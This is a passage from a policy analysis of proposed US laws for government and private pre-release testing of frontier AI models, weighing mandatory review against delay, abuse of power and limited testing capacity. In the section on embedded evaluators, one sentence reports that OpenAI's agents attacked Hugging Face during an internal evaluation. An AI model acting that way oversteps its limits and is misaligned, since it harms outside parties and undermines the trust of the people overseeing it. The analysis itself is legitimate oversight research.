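Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that appeared two days after the executive order. Its main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These developers would have to publish risk frameworks and reports and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check their compliance. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’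 draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times its present allocation, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The pair then introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which turns one part of the draft into a bill. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and produce transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Restrepo (2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) thinks it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. However, an audit of what a company has published is not the same as a government test of its model, so CAISI would still depend on voluntary agreements for access under a bill that relies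 on audits.

### A model's path through the American AI Security Act

The newest bill comes closest to a mandatory government test. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Gottheimer first announced it in September, which New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported as its introduction. The bill's reviews would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider scope than the executive order's.

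The following example of how the process would work is based on MeriTalk's account of the bill. Suppose a developer has finished a covered model and wants to release it on 1 April.

1. On 1 March the developer gives the NSA access to the model and explains how it trained and tested the model and how it plans to deploy it.
2. The NSA has until 31 March to complete its review. If it finishes on time and recommends nothing, the developer can release the model on 1 April as planned.
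3. If the NSA needs longer, it can extend the review once, to 30 April.
4. Suppose the NSA finds that the model helps with hacking too readily and recommends a stronger classifier. The developer would generally have to put this in place before releasing the model.
5. If the government does not complete the process in time, the developer may release the model anyway.

If the developer substantially modified the model, the new version would go through the same process. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations. If those regulations started the 30 days only when officials considered a submission complete, officials could delay a release by asking for more documents. The regulations would also need to settle who confirms that a developer has followed a recommendation. And if a repair counted as a substantial modification, each round of repairs could start another review of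 up to 60 days.

The bill lets a developer release a model if the NSA misses its review deadline. This prevents officials from delaying a model by doing nothing, but it also means that a dangerous model could be released because the NSA was short of staff. Requiring models to wait until the review is complete would be safer if the agency were well run, but it would let officials delay a release indefinitely. The bill's rule seems the better choice for a government that has never reviewed every frontier model, provided that the NSA can still warn the public or the developer about what it has found.

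It is hard to say how often the deadline would pass. If five developers each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have 20 reviews to complete. Spread evenly over the year, one or two reviews would be under way at any time if each took 30 days, and three or four if each took 60. But releases are not evenly spaced. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 came out in the same week of September, and a specialist in biological weapons could not easily have worked on both at once.

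The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. A week after introducing it, Gottheimer described AI legislation as work for the next Congress. Any such bill would also need either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and the president has promised in an order to avoid "overly burdensome regulation".

### The case for compulsion

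A voluntary scheme covers only developers that agree to it. In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not signed an agreement with CAISI. The Congressional Research Service identifies three gaps in the order's approach: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. A law could close all three, but a badly drafted one could repeat the last two. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office said in its *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

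Mandatory access would also treat competitors alike. At present, a cautious company that gives the government a month with its model before release may lose customers to one that gives only a few days. If every covered developer had to provide 30 days of access, none would gain an advantage by offering less.

Developers might also be better protected under a law than they are now. De Mooy accepts that reviewing dangerous models before release is reasonable, but asks whether officials will follow a process with published thresholds, fixed deadlines and someone accountable for the results. Under export rules, the government for decades published the key length at which it controlled encryption products, but kept its methods of assessing them secret. It could similarly publish a rough level of computing or ability at which developers should expect a review.

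The Fable 5 suspension makes this argument considerably stronger. Anthropic received no detailed reasons and had no hearing before it had to act, and it regained access to its market when the Commerce Department was satisfied. The government is evidently willing to stop a release, so the choice is partly about whether rules should govern that power. Anthropic wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. Its support calls for some caution, because a large company can afford to comply with such rules more easily than a new competitor can.

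### The case against it

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, a 60-day review would use up between a sixth and two-thirds of a top developer's lead. The developer could continue its research during the review, so it would lose sales more than technical progress. Trump has raised a broader concern, telling reporters that he did not want restrictions to leave the country second to China.

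A delay can also harm security. Network defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and they lost access to Fable 5 during the June suspension. The executive order partly addresses this by letting trusted partners use a model before the public can. A mandatory scheme would need a similar exception, or the review would hold back defenders too.

A more serious objection is the government's weak capacity to test models. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves the resources for its benchmarking unclear. The NSA is much larger, but nobody outside the government knows how many of its staff could test a frontier model. Requiring companies to submit models to an agency that cannot examine them properly would add cost and might give the public false confidence. Congress could reduce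 this risk by funding the testers before it imposes the requirement. The secrecy of the current framework would also be harder to defend if participation were compulsory, because a company could break rules it had never been allowed to read.

Officials could also misuse the power for political ends. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that if officials help choose a model's first users, the government could punish companies in conflict with the administration. The supply chain label and the June directive both applied to the same company, and a legal power to block releases would give officials more leverage than either. A statute could limit the danger by requiring written reasons, setting a short deadline and allowing a quick appeal to a court. The American AI Security Act sets a deadline. But the evidence would be classified, so a court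 would be least able to question the technical judgement of the official best placed to abuse the power.

Government access also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding details of every leading model would become an attractive target for foreign spies.

The burden on small developers depends mostly on which ones the law covers. The $500 million revenue threshold in the Great American AI Act would exempt a start-up entirely. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill bases coverage on the computing used in training, so a small company with one very large model could have the same duties as Google. Training computing is the better measure of danger, since a model's abilities do not depend on its owner's sales, but using it is more likely to discourage newcomers.

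Even with more money, open developers would have fewer ways to act on the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA recommends a stronger classifier, a company with a closed model can add one, but a classifier on an open model achieves little because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. The NSA could only recommend changing the open model itself or keeping it private. Stopping someone from publishing weights may also raise free speech problems that do not arise with a paid service. The export rules already exempt widely available software, and the Harvard Law Review essay connects this exemption to the constitutional protection of free access to information.

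On balance, the evidence supports a narrow duty better than a broad one. Under the narrow duty, anyone training a model above a published threshold, including those planning an open release, would have to notify the government and give it access for a fixed time. This duty would have applied to Meta, and it would not have given the Commerce Department any new way to shut down Fable 5. A power to block releases is much harder to justify while the testers' capacity is unproven and officials have no agreed standard for how dangerous a model must be to be blocked.

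### Private evaluators as an alternative

Private bodies could do some of this work. Under the Great American AI Act, one of two different arrangements being discussed, CAISI would license verification organisations and large developers would have to hire one. Testing could then grow with the industry without the government having to recruit every specialist itself. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows the draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which suggests the checks might cover more than whether a company has published the right documents.

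A licence would stop developers from doing without private evaluators, as they can now, but each developer would still choose and pay the firm that judges it. An evaluator known for being strict might lose clients to a more lenient one. CAISI could counter this by assigning evaluators to developers, or by repeating a sample of the evaluators' tests and withdrawing the licences of those that missed obvious faults. Either approach would require CAISI to keep skilled testers of its own.

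The other arrangement embeds outside evaluators in the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier developers to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic planned to provide desks, access badges and company laptops. Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators could avoid the rushed testing that has weakened many evaluations. By following a model from training onward, they would not have to learn about it in the last week before launch, and they could see how the company uses it internally. That would have been valuable in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Because no release was involved, a review tied to a release date would not have covered that evaluation.

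But evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and they depend on the company for access. They can report a problem if their contract allows it, but they cannot stop a release. The scheme also covers only companies that volunteer, although Amodei wanted every frontier company to take part.

Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is clearly right about clearances when tests involve nuclear weapons or the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. His point about capacity is weaker, because the government is also short of testers and private firms can often pay specialists more. Private evaluators could take over routine tests of safeguards and check that companies keep their promises, which would free government staff for the classified questions. But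 a developer could still refuse both kinds of evaluator unless a law required it to admit at least one.
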